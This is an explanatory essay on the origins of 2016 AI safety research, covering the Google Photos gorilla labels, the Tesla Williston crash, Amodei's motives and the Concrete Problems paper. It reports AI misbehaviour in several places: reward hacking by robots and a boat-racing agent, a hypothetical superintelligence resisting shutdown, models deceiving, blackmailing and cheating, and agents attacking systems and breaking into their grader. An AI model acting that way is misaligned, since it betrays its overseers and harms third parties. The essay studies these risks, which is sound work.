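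The New York Times tested the app again in 2023 with 44 pictures of people, animals and objects. PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) summarises the results. Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although some of the pictures showed primates. Google's spokesman said the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple's photo app also failed to find gorillas, except where the word "gorilla" appeared in a picture, such as on a roll of Gorilla Tape.

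### Why blocking a label can be the sensible fix

A short calculation shows why Google might decide this even if the network had become very accurate. Suppose that the label is worth $b$ to a user when the picture really shows a gorilla, and does harm $h$ when it shows a person. If $p$ is the probability of a gorilla, and the only other possibility is a person, the app should show the label only when

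$$p\,b > (1-p)\,h \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{h}{b+h}$$

If the harm is 10,000 times the benefit, $p$ must be above 0.9999. That cut-off is unsafe to apply to a network's raw confidence scores, because in the 2014 fooling experiments networks gave scores that high to meaningless patterns.

Ordinary training also leaves out $h$. The cross-entropy for a picture of a person depends only on the probability given to "person", so mistaking someone for a gorilla adds no more to the loss than mistaking them for a statue. Google Photos had been labelling dogs as horses in May, and in a test each of those mistakes would have raised the error rate as much as the one Alciné found.

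In April 2020 the organisation AlgorithmWatch tested Google Vision, a service that labels images for other companies' software. The service returned the label "gun" for a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer. With a salmon-coloured overlay on the hand, the label became "monocular", according to AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*. Google apologised, and within days the service no longer returned "gun" for the picture. The service now uses a cut-off, showing that label only when the software assigns it high confidence, according to Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*.

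Blocking a label doesn't require changing the network's weights, so the network behind Google Photos may still give some people a high score for "gorilla". Outsiders can no longer check, because the app would hide the mistake.

Google kept the block for eight years, which is some evidence that it could not be sure of a repair. In a program made of written rules, an engineer could look for the faulty rule and delete it, but a deep network has no such rule. Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on deep networks, told WNYC that people would have to explain specific mistakes to the machine, using thousands or millions of examples to catch all the different types. But few people need to search their own photos for gorillas, so Google had little reason to take even a tiny risk. The block would have made commercial sense even if Google's engineers had understood the network completely.

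### What is known of the cause

Dario Amodei, who had worked at Google before moving to OpenAI, gave his explanation in an August 2016 interview published by the Future of Life Institute (Conn, 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*). He blamed a combination of the classifier and its training data, saying that much of the data showed white people and that the system had encountered monkeys but never a person with a different skin colour. "Never" is probably an exaggeration, but the general explanation is plausible. The failure is a case of distributional shift, since the app's users were more varied than the people in its training pictures.

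Google disclosed much less. Alciné asked what kinds of images and people it had used in training, and Google did not answer him in the statements that the BBC quoted. According to Techdirt's *Google's Photo App Tags Photos Of Black People As 'Gorillas'*, Zunger did mention poor lighting and low resolution, and said that the software had also mislabelled people of all races as dogs. PetaPixel wrote in 2023 that Google had blamed a shortage of Black people in its training data, but the company's quoted statements from 2015 do not include that explanation. The closest is Zunger's promise to recognise dark-skinned faces better, which implies that the software recognised them less well than lighter-skinned ones.

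The two explanations could both be true. Concerts are often dark, and a network trained on few examples of dark-skinned people might do worst in bad light. To separate the causes, Google could have compared error rates for people with light and dark skin in the same lighting, or retrained the network on a more balanced training set and tested it again. Neither Google's statements nor Amodei's interview mentions such a result.

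AlgorithmWatch's overlays come closer to an experiment because they change only one part of a picture. In a later test of cartoon characters on Google Vision, darkening the skin with an overlay changed the label from human to animal in most cases. The tests don't show why, and they covered a small number of drawings and a different product from Google Photos. Kayser-Bril lists three possible reasons: too few Black people in the training pictures, racist labels from the people who tagged them, and training that did not aim at fairness. He concludes that nobody can identify the cause without an independent audit.

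Amodei thought the app should have detected that the input was unfamiliar and been more careful. That would help with inputs that look very different from the training data. But the experiments on confidence scores later that year suggest it would have been harder here. The scores gave the least warning when new inputs differed only slightly from familiar ones, and an ordinary photograph of a person with darker skin looks much like other photographs of people.

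### Flickr's tags, five weeks earlier

The mistake was probably foreseeable, because Yahoo's photo site Flickr had already made it in public. Flickr began to tag pictures automatically in early May 2015. On 21 May, CNNMoney (2015) reported that Flickr had tagged a portrait of a Black man "ape" and "animal", and pictures of concentration camps "sport" and "jungle gym".

Flickr corrected the portrait's tags, said it was working on a fix for the rest, and noted that the software learned from tags users deleted. It also removed some words from the software's vocabulary, according to Privacy International's *Image recognition software fails at automated tagging*, so both companies removed labels. In its statement, Yahoo did not explain the cause or say what kind of model Flickr used, so the case is not clear evidence about deep networks.

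The software had also tagged a white woman in face paint as "ape" and "animal", from which CNNMoney inferred that skin colour did not seem to matter. One picture is too little evidence for that, because a system could make the mistake with people of every colour and still make it ten times as often with Black people. Detecting such a difference would require error rates for each group.

Zunger called the label one of the bugs "you 'never' want to see happen", so he was evidently familiar with this kind of error. After the Flickr reports, anyone testing a photo labeller had good reason to run it on many pictures of Black people and look for animal labels. How thoroughly Google had done this is not public. The failure may therefore have been due more to inadequate testing than to anyone's inability to predict it, and testers would not have needed to understand the network to test for it.

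### The crash at Williston

On 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across a divided highway near Williston, Florida, in front of an oncoming Tesla Model S. The Tesla's driver was using Autopilot, which kept the car in its lane, held a set speed and slowed down behind slower vehicles. Neither he nor the car braked, and the car went under the trailer at 74 miles an hour. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed him.

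The crash became public on 30 June, after the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had come out earlier that month, so the crash was not part of the public evidence behind it. In a blog post quoted by The Next Web (2016), Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a brightly lit sky. DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) described this as a failure of the car's camera, which makes the crash sound like an image-labelling error with a fatal result.

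The fullest official account is *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal fault.

The car used a camera and a radar to warn the driver of collisions and to brake in an emergency. Tesla had designed these functions for slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. If the camera detected an object but could not classify it as a vehicle, emergency braking required the radar to detect the object too. The car's records contain no sign that it registered the trailer as a moving hazard or as a stationary object.

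Tesla's explanation may still be right about the camera. The weather was clear, and the sun, high behind the car, would have lit up the white side of the trailer. But investigators recovered camera images only from an earlier, unrelated event, so nobody could rerun the software on images from the crash to see what it missed.

NHTSA's tests suggest that better contrast might not have helped. On a test track, a Tesla avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither it nor a Mercedes responded effectively to vehicles crossing its path. NHTSA also asked a dozen manufacturers about emergency braking in their models up to 2016, and none said it was designed for collisions with crossing vehicles. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect in design or performance (NHTSA, 2017).

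The NTSB asked a broader question and was more critical. According to the owner's manual, the steering function was for roads that vehicles join and leave by ramps. The highway at Williston had ordinary junctions, but the software let the driver use Autopilot there anyway. It also did little to keep his attention. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of his 41-minute trip and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of those 37 minutes. It displayed seven reminders to hold the wheel and sounded a chime after six. A brief touch met the system's requirement, though having a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of where a driver is looking.

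The two drivers had a clear view of each other for up to 10.4 seconds. The Tesla driver's last action was to raise the car's set speed to 74 mph, 1 minute and 51 seconds before the crash. Investigators could not establish why he was inattentive. They gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention, which they attributed to overreliance on the automation. Autopilot's design contributed by allowing him to stop paying attention for so long.

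The NHTSA and NTSB findings are compatible, because a system can work as designed, which is roughly what NHTSA examined, and still lead people to use it dangerously.

### Whether opacity contributed

None of the NTSB's 13 findings concerns a neural network or the difficulty of explaining one. Even if the camera's software included a deep network, a fully readable program with the same specification would not have been designed to brake for a crossing truck either. At least the people who built such systems knew about this limitation. The investigators found that the car lacked a way to keep drivers from relying on it in situations it could not handle.

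Secrecy, another kind of opacity, did affect the investigation. Only Tesla could retrieve and interpret the car's data, using its own software, and the NTSB concluded that outsiders cannot analyse or verify such data without the manufacturer. Because this opacity was not intrinsic to the software, the NTSB could recommend remedying it with a standard set of data that its investigators could read.

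In September 2016 Tesla shortened the time that drivers using Autopilot could keep their hands off the wheel, and made the steering function unavailable for up to an hour after three warnings. But drivers could still turn Autopilot on wherever the lane markings were good enough. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 hit a truck that was crossing its path in Delray Beach, Florida. The driver had Autopilot on and was killed, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. The truck had come out of a private driveway, so this road, like the one at Williston, could be entered without a ramp. The car was a different model with three more years of development behind it, but the circumstances were very similar, and this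 kind of failure had been foreseeable since the 2017 report.

A later NHTSA investigation, closed in April 2024, again focused on people and examined how Autopilot might make drivers supervise the car less effectively. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for another fatal crash, in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. The driver had been using Autopilot and was looking for a phone he had dropped. The claims concerned Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings about it, and did not depend on whether anyone could explain a neural network's outputs.

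### Why case reports give no failure rates

Each case proves that a failure can reach real users, which laboratory experiments can only suggest. These cases can also expose errors too rare to show up in a test set, since a service that labels 100 million photographs will make a one-in-a-million mistake about 100 times.

Reports of such mistakes don't show how common they are. To compute an error rate, somebody would have to know how many pictures of people Google Photos had labelled and how many of those labels were wrong. Google gave neither number, and Alciné could only report on his own collection.

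Tesla did publish a number of miles, but it supports almost no conclusion. The company wrote that this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles on Autopilot, compared with one in every 94 million miles for all vehicles in the United States. If $\lambda$ is the number of deaths to expect over that distance, and deaths occur independently, the chances of at least one death and of at most one are

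$$1 - e^{-\lambda} \qquad \text{and} \qquad e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)$$

The first chance falls to 2.5% when $\lambda$ is 0.025, and the second falls to 2.5% when $\lambda$ is 5.57. At the usual 95% level, a single death is therefore compatible with any rate from about 0.02 to 4.3 deaths per 100 million miles. The national rate was about 1.06, so Autopilot might have been anywhere from fifty times safer than the average vehicle to four times as dangerous.

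The comparison is also flawed because the national figure includes old cars and every kind of road, while Autopilot ran on new cars and, if drivers followed the manual, mostly on highways. Drivers were supposed to supervise the software, so the Autopilot figure doesn't isolate the software's reliability from the driver's.

Even a regulator with access to company data had trouble measuring the safety of automatic steering. In January 2017 NHTSA reported that crashes serious enough to set off an airbag had become almost 40% less frequent in Teslas after the company added the feature. The consultancy Quality Control Systems Corporation disputed the figure in *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). By then the NTSB had recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report crashes together with the miles driven with automation switched on. Waymo's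 published mileage is similarly useful because it lets outsiders calculate crash rates.

Counting news stories would not give a failure rate either, because offensive or deadly failures attract far more attention than ordinary ones. Google's confusion of dogs with horses got little more than a passing mention. A speech recogniser that does much worse on some accents, as Baidu's did, could inconvenience many people every day even if no single garbled sentence were worth reporting.

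## What researchers said had moved them, and how they argued for safety work

On 27 June 2016, at a workshop at Carnegie Mellon University, Dario Amodei explained why he and five co-authors had turned to AI safety. Six days earlier they had published a research agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei was then at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and had earlier worked on Baidu's speech recognisers. He said they had all come to the subject through their work with deep neural networks, which had become very powerful but could also be "very opaque" and behave in "very unpredictable ways". He expected these problems to matter more as people used such systems where mistakes are dangerous.

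### Amodei's account of his motives

These quotations come from a machine-made transcript of Amodei's talk, also called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The transcript contains errors, such as "Nick Bostonramm" for the philosopher Nick Bostrom, so the quoted wording may not be exact. It can be checked against the recording listed in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016). The general meaning is more reliable, because Amodei gave much the same account twice more within thirteen months.

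He described three stages in the August 2016 interview that Conn published. First, he had found that a speech recogniser could be almost as good as a person on clean recordings of American speakers but terrible on accents or noise. The mislabelled pictures in Google Photos then reinforced this impression. Over the previous year he had also become interested in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. Google had begun to use it to control the power in its data centres. He said that more can go wrong once a program controls physical things, often in quite mundane ways.

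Amodei told the story again in July 2017 to Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. This time he spoke of "silent, random failure", which no engineer wants in a system that people's safety depends on. He hoped for principles that would give at least statistical guarantees about how a system behaves, instead of a separate patch for each product.

He was describing systems he had trained himself, and Baidu's published results support what he said about accents and noise. But he gave this account after he had changed research topics, when people tend to make their reasons sound neater than they were. He also had listeners to persuade. He told Wiblin that many machine learning researchers thought AI safety was about machines rising up against their makers, and a story about failing speech recognisers is a good answer to that. In the same interview he said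 he had known the AI safety community's work for a while and disliked how abstract it was. So the failures probably didn't first make him aware of the subject, but they seem to have given him a way to work on it by experiment.

Amodei also spoke for his co-authors, but his account oversimplifies the motives of at least two of them. Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, had already written an essay called *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. It opens with the public debate about AI risk and mentions Bostrom's book on superintelligence rather than a network that had failed. Paul Christiano of Berkeley had been blogging about controlling AI since 2015. Amodei's account fits Chris Olah, the other lead author, better. Olah made opacity the focus of his career, and in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* he compares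 the networks to an alien organism that everyone should be desperate to understand.

### The agenda of June 2016

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of a real AI system. In an accident, the designer had some task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system did something harmful and unexpected instead. They treat deliberate attacks separately, as a security topic, so the definition excludes most of the work on adversarial examples and hidden voice commands.

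They sort accidents by where the design went wrong, and illustrate each kind with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

The designer may have specified the wrong objective, so that even a perfect learner would do harm. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase in its path, which is a negative side effect. A robot rewarded for seeing no dirt may disable its own vision, which is reward hacking.

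Sometimes the designer knows the right objective, but checking it often is impractical. A cleaning robot cannot ask about every object it finds, so it may throw away somebody's phone along with the sweet wrappers. Scalable oversight is the problem of getting good behaviour from so little feedback.

Even a system with the right objective can go wrong as it learns. A cleaning robot needs safe exploration so that it can try out mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. It also needs robustness to distributional shift, so that it doesn't use in an office the harsh chemicals that worked on a factory floor.

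Amodei and his co-authors expected accidents to matter more because reinforcement learning was becoming practical, programs and their surroundings were getting more complex, and people were giving machines more autonomy.

### Distributional shift in the paper

Of the five problems, distributional shift is closest to the speech and vision results. It arises when the inputs a system meets in use are distributed differently from its training inputs. Amodei and colleagues want such a system to do well often on the new inputs, and to be able to tell when it is doing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person.

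They reported that a speech recogniser trained on clean speech does very badly in noise, yet is often highly confident in its wrong answers. Some of them had seen this while training recognisers. They gave no figures, and the experiments that Hendrycks and Gimpel published four months later only partly agree, since one small speech network's scores separated noisy recordings from clean ones almost perfectly. The remark is good evidence that overconfident errors occurred, but it tells us little about how common they were.

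Some of the remedies they review start from an assumption called covariate shift. The mix of inputs changes, but the right answer to any given input does not:

$$p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x)$$

A developer can then estimate the error rate in use from old test data by giving each example the weight $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$. Take the recogniser from the beginning, which gets 5% of words wrong in quiet rooms and 60% wrong in traffic. Quiet rooms supply 99% of its test words but only half of the words in use. Each quiet word gets a weight of 0.5/0.99, or 0.505, and each traffic word a weight of 0.5/0.01, or 50:

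$$0.99 \times 0.505 \times 5\% + 0.01 \times 50 \times 60\% = 32.5\%$$

That is the correct error rate in use, and calculating it required no new labels. But a test set of 1,000 words would contain only ten spoken in traffic, and each one the recogniser got wrong would add five percentage points to the estimate. The method could not work if the test set contained no words spoken in traffic.

The assumption can also be false. A New Zealander's "pen" can sound like an American's "pin", so the right transcript of a short sound depends on who is speaking. Checking the assumption requires labelled examples from the new conditions, which the developer lacks. Amodei and his co-authors thought this especially worrying for safety because the system could fail without anyone noticing.

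Another approach gives up on predicting well and only estimates how badly the system is doing, again without labels. Suppose three programs answer the same yes-or-no questions, each is right with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. Any two of them then agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

If two programs make mistakes independently, agree 82% of the time and do better than guessing, each must be right 90% of the time. If the agreement drops to 58% in a new setting, accuracy has dropped to 70%. Research on adversarial examples gives reason to doubt that the mistakes are independent. When two very different digit classifiers both misread an altered digit, they usually chose the same wrong answer. Programs that share their mistakes will agree with one another and so look accurate.

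A simpler remedy is to train on many kinds of data, which one of the authors had found to help in Deep Speech 2. The authors still wanted a way to detect conditions that the training had not covered. They were more excited about what a program that can act might do after detecting them. For example, it could move closer to the speaker or practise on accented speech. They thought hardly anyone had studied such responses.

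Researchers proposed a test that involved training a leading speech system on a standard dataset so that its confidence matches its accuracy on noisy and accented speech, even where its accuracy is poor.

### The argument in six steps

The paper, the talk and the August interview each contain part of an argument for safety research, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Deep networks sometimes fail in ways that neither their test scores nor an inspection of them had led anyone to expect.
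2. Such failures have general causes, so they will recur in new products.
3. People will build these networks into systems that act on the world with less and less supervision.
4. In those systems, similar failures could do serious harm before anyone can step in.
5. Fixing faults one at a time will not be enough.
6. Researchers can make useful progress on the general causes now.

The speech and vision experiments support step 1 well, although many of the failures were unexpected only because nobody had tested for them.

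Good evidence also supports step 2. The same weaknesses appeared in networks with different designs, training data and makers. But some of them also appeared in simple models whose weights anyone could read, so the general cause seems to be learning from a limited set of examples, which does not require a deep network.

Step 3 was a forecast in 2016. The evidence available then was programs that played Atari games and Go and, for Amodei, the data centres. The forecast has turned out to be right, as companies now run large teams of AI agents on tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

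Most of the difficulty is in step 4. Amodei and his co-authors write that systems which only make recommendations to people, such as speech systems, have "relatively limited potential to cause harm". A person can ignore a garbled transcript. By the authors' own account, then, the recognisers that supplied most of the evidence were not the systems to worry about.

They connect recognisers to dangerous agents by arguing that agents also depend on perception. If a program that controls a power grid wrongly infers, with high confidence, that one region is short of power, it may overload the grid. A safety check that relies on a trained network to determine whether a route is clear may fail in the same way. The argument is sound in showing that errors of perception will carry over into action, but how much harm they do depends on the other safeguards engineers add, such as speed limits, backup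 sensors or a person who can switch the system off. The paper gives no case of an autonomous system hurting someone because its network failed, and its cleaning robot is fictional.

On step 5, the authors concede that engineers had handled many current problems with ad hoc fixes, such as a hard-coded rule that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. They argue that this works only while the dangers are few and known in advance, which won't be true of a robot on a search-and-rescue mission. That is plausible, but they infer it from the size of the task and don't test it.

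Colleagues doubted step 6 the most. The day *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was published, Christiano and Greg Brockman acknowledged in OpenAI's statement, *Concrete AI Safety Problems* (2016), that many machine learning researchers wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet. The paper addressed this doubt by listing experiments small enough to start at once. One was to train a program to balance a pole when it learns its reward in only 10% of attempts. Amodei said in his talk that people at OpenAI had built a couple of the ideas into the company's public training software within days.

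### What speech and vision could and could not support

The evidence from recognisers directly supports concern about one of the five problems, distributional shift, and gives some indirect support to concern about another, reward hacking. If a trained network judges how well an agent is doing, the agent has an incentive to find inputs that the network wrongly scores highly. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites adversarial examples as a reason to expect that an agent could find such inputs. The searches that evolved fooling images are a closer parallel, because they looked for inputs that image classifiers would wrongly score highly.

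Researchers cited other cases of reward hacking. In one, an evolutionary search for a timekeeping circuit produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. In others, programs trained on video games learned to exploit bugs in the games.

Speech recognisers provide no evidence about side effects, safe exploration or scalable oversight. A recogniser does not act on its surroundings, so it cannot damage them or learn by trying things out, and its builders had thousands of hours of labelled recordings to train it on. The case for working on these three problems rests mostly on reasoning about how people specify and supervise tasks. That reasoning may be good, but Amodei's story about accents does not strengthen it.

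Opacity plays an even smaller part in the paper, which never uses the word "opaque". Near the end, it gives one line to understanding what complicated systems are doing, listed among six related topics that include privacy and fairness. Most of the proposed remedies don't depend on reading a network's weights. For example, a team can measure whether a recogniser's confidence matches its accuracy without knowing how the recogniser works.

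Opacity matters more in the talk, where Amodei added a fourth trend to the paper's three. This trend is toward systems made of several deep networks that feed one another, which make it harder for people to understand what is going on and to intervene. If people can't tell what a system is doing, they are a weaker safeguard against its mistakes, so opacity makes step 4 more likely even if it causes none of the failures.

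A year later Amodei told Wiblin that the link between a reward and the behaviour it produces can also be very opaque. OpenAI had trained a program on a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets. The boat kept circling in a small lagoon full of targets and never finished the race. Anyone could read the scoring rule, and being able to read the network as well would not have prevented researchers from choosing that rule.

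### Mars, human brains and accuracy

Andrew Ng, who had been Amodei's boss at Baidu, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. At Carnegie Mellon, Amodei said he agreed with much of this, but that people can and should study overpopulation on Earth, and some of what they learn may apply to Mars if they ever get there.

Giving this reply meant conceding that it was too early to work on superintelligence directly, which avoided a quarrel about when it might arrive. That helped with sceptics. Amodei told Conn's listeners that Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries, had praised those who wrote the paper as the right people asking the right questions. But the reply works only if lessons from current systems apply to future ones. That is less certain for AI than for overcrowding, which is much the same on any planet, because a future AI system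 might fail in ways that no speech recogniser can.

Amodei acknowledged to Wiblin in 2017 that safety work might turn out to be ordinary machine learning with no bearing on more powerful systems. He said he would still be happy to have improved machine learning. If the work did matter, he thought an early start would be very valuable. This is a reasonable argument for one researcher who enjoys the work either way, but a weaker one for a whole field, which could have put the same effort into privacy or fairness.

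Another objection is that people are opaque too. Patients trust surgeons without being able to read their neurons. Amodei made the comparison himself in early 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said that no quality engineer could guarantee that a given person will never do a particular bad thing, and that the same is true of AI models.

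Opacity alone can't be a reason to distrust something. But people have had long experience of how other people fail. They know that a tired driver is dangerous, and would not have guessed that adding a faint pattern to a photo of a panda could make a neural network label it a gibbon. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) also notes that people can sometimes recognise when they are out of their depth.

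Copies of one program also tend to fail together. Suppose 1,000 human drivers and 1,000 copies of one program each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of misjudging a new road layout. The expected number of mistakes is one in both cases, but the drivers' mistakes will be scattered, while the copies will probably all get it right or all get it wrong. However, a company can repair every copy overnight, which nobody can do with drivers.

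A third group of critics would rather have an accurate system than an explained one. They argue that if an opaque network diagnoses a disease better than a readable model, patients are better off with the network. The 2016 authors largely shared this view, since they wanted reliable performance and well-calibrated confidence scores. They disagreed with the critics about how far to trust the accuracy figure outside the test, and how high it has to be. Amodei told Wiblin that self-driving cars had been 99.9% safe for almost a decade but needed to be 99.999% safe.

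Amodei gave two further replies in his April 2025 essay on interpretability. He noted that the law requires lenders to be able to explain mortgage decisions, so opaque models can't be used for them however accurate they are. He also argued that tests of behaviour are least reliable for detecting deception, since looking for it that way is like asking people whether they are terrorists. The second is the better argument for explanation, but it applies only to systems that might mislead their testers, which nobody in 2016 suspected image classifiers of doing.

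### The separate route through superintelligence

Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley had come to AI safety by asking what would happen if people built a machine much more intelligent than themselves and gave it a slightly wrong goal. They had not started from failures in neural networks. Resources and power help with almost any goal, so the machine would tend to acquire them, and it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off. In the best-known example, a machine built to make paper clips takes over the world to make more of them. *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk MIRI's director gave at Google, starts with a machine told to fill a cauldron and soon turns to the problem of giving it a suspend button.

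The two arguments differ most on whether greater competence makes a system safer. A speech recogniser fails in a café because it isn't good enough, so more data and better training make it safer. Better training makes the paper-clip machine more dangerous, because the danger comes from how good it is at its task. The second argument also doesn't depend on opacity. A machine with the wrong goal would be dangerous even if its builders could follow every calculation, though they would have a better chance of noticing the problem in time.

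Long-term worries about AI overlap with accident risk in the first category of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), wrong objectives, which remain harmful even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Amodei said at Carnegie Mellon that the long-term worries could be seen as extreme versions of accident risk, but he disagreed about method with the people who raised them. Olah's blog post announcing the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". MIT Technology Review described the paper as Google's attempt at a middle way.

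Amodei told Wiblin he thought it perhaps more likely than not that making powerful systems safe would be manageable, but he could see no reason in principle why such a system couldn't destroy humanity. He did not accept that catastrophe was the default outcome, as some people at MIRI believed, or that avoiding it required solving some extremely hard mathematical problem. He mainly objected that long chains of reasoning go wrong when nobody checks them against experiments.

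MIRI was also moving towards present-day systems. Its 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* starts from the idea that future general systems may have much in common with current machine learning. The first difficulty it lists, that actions are hard to evaluate, is close to the problem of scalable oversight. By then the two camps shared several research problems but still disagreed about why those problems mattered.

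### Amodei's reasons in 2025 and 2026

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, gave two reasons for founding the company. The first was that in 2019 and 2020 he and his colleagues had noticed that models improved steadily with more computing power and data, which implied huge economic and military consequences. The second was that the models were "very unpredictable", because developers grow them more than they build them. He added that nobody knows what a model can do until a million people have used it. In 2016 he had worried that a network would unexpectedly fail at its task, and now he also worried that it would unexpectedly succeed at something dangerous.

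Two of his co-authors, John Schulman and Steinhardt, also updated the agenda in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), written with Hendrycks and Carlini. The paper cites the new risks of large-scale models and gives the detection of hazards its own heading, "Monitoring".

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that there was now ample evidence that AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control. His examples were sycophancy, deception, blackmail and cheating on programming tasks. He rejected the claim that powerful systems will inevitably seek power, calling it a vague argument with hidden assumptions, including that a model single-mindedly pursues one goal. He argued instead that models behave strangely for many reasons, that some of this behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and that it could eventually threaten everyone as models become more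 capable.

The argument still goes from observed failures to a general risk, as it did in 2016, but the evidence fits it much better. The failures now occur in systems that can plan and act, so the argument no longer has to extrapolate from recognisers to agents. The step from small harms to very large ones remains uncertain. People on the superintelligence side were not persuaded. One commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a response to the essay, objected that the single-minded pursuit of a goal was a carefully argued conclusion, not a hidden assumption.

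In September, Amodei called for slower progress and gave two new reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. Opacity is still part of the argument, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists interpretability among the things he wanted developers to spend the extra time on.

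One passage in that essay is in tension with his answer to Ng. Amodei wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The networks of 2016 were far weaker still, yet he had argued then that studying them was the right preparation for future systems. The two positions are compatible if the early work was worth doing but not worth a delay. Even so, the later remark implies that lessons from early systems applied less to later ones than he had hoped.

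In November he described his motives again in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He had joined the field in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research, and had quickly realised that AI could bring about "great good *and* great ill". He links to the 2016 paper as early work on AI's risks, but his account of how he came to it doesn't mention accents, noise or Google Photos. Both versions may be true, but the older one is better evidence of what moved him at the time, because he gave it within weeks of the paper and described things he had seen in his own work.

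Amodei also has more at stake now. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a reason to scrutinize his proposals for regulation, but a much weaker reason to doubt what he said in 2016, when he was a researcher at Google and then, from that summer, at OpenAI, and had no company of his own.

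## How funders, governments and researchers took the problem up

In 2015, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for research on making AI reliable, before Amodei and his co-authors called for it. By the end of 2016, private donors, the US military and the White House had all taken an interest. They gave many different reasons, and the opacity of deep networks was seldom the first they gave.

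### The open letter and its research priorities

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation in Boston, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI and then published an open letter. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice dated 11 January from CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, reports over 70 early signatories. More than 8,000 people had signed by the following winter.

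The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is a few paragraphs long. Its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The signatories included Hinton, Sutskever, LeCun and Bengio, who had built the new networks, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who feared superintelligence. Christiano and Steinhardt, two of Amodei's later co-authors, also signed. Hardly anyone could disagree with a text this general, so we can infer little from the signatures about what worried each person. The letter does not mention opacity or give an example of a system that failed.

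Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) give the reasons in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a longer paper that accompanied the open letter of the same name. They divide the technical work into four areas. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validity means that a system built to that specification doesn't behave in unwanted ways. Security means keeping out people who want to manipulate the system. Control means that people can still correct a system if it turns out to be wrong once it is running.

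They explain the difference between verification and validity with the form that a proof about a system takes:

$$\text{if the environment satisfies } \phi, \text{ then the behaviour satisfies } \psi$$

A system can still do harm even if such a proof is correct. The assumption $\phi$ may be false in the real world, as it would be if a speech recogniser proved reliable in quiet rooms were used in a café. The requirement $\psi$ may also be a bad one. A robot vacuum cleaner required to pick up as much dirt as possible can comply by emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. No proof can rule out a bad requirement, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to compare $\psi$ with.

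Russell and his co-authors thought that learning made verification harder. They argued that the guarantees from statistical theory mostly assumed independent examples from one distribution, and even then required far too many of them. This criticism is fair to the classical bounds, but it understates the value of the simple guarantee from a held-back test set.

The paper mentions neural networks once, in a remark about earlier attempts to verify them, and never describes a learned system as hard to understand. It comes closest to the subject in the part on long-term research, which recommends studying how a system's learned versions of human concepts might fail in radically new situations. The same part discusses superintelligence at length. Russell and colleagues justify this attention by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house will probably never burn down.

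### The grants of 2015

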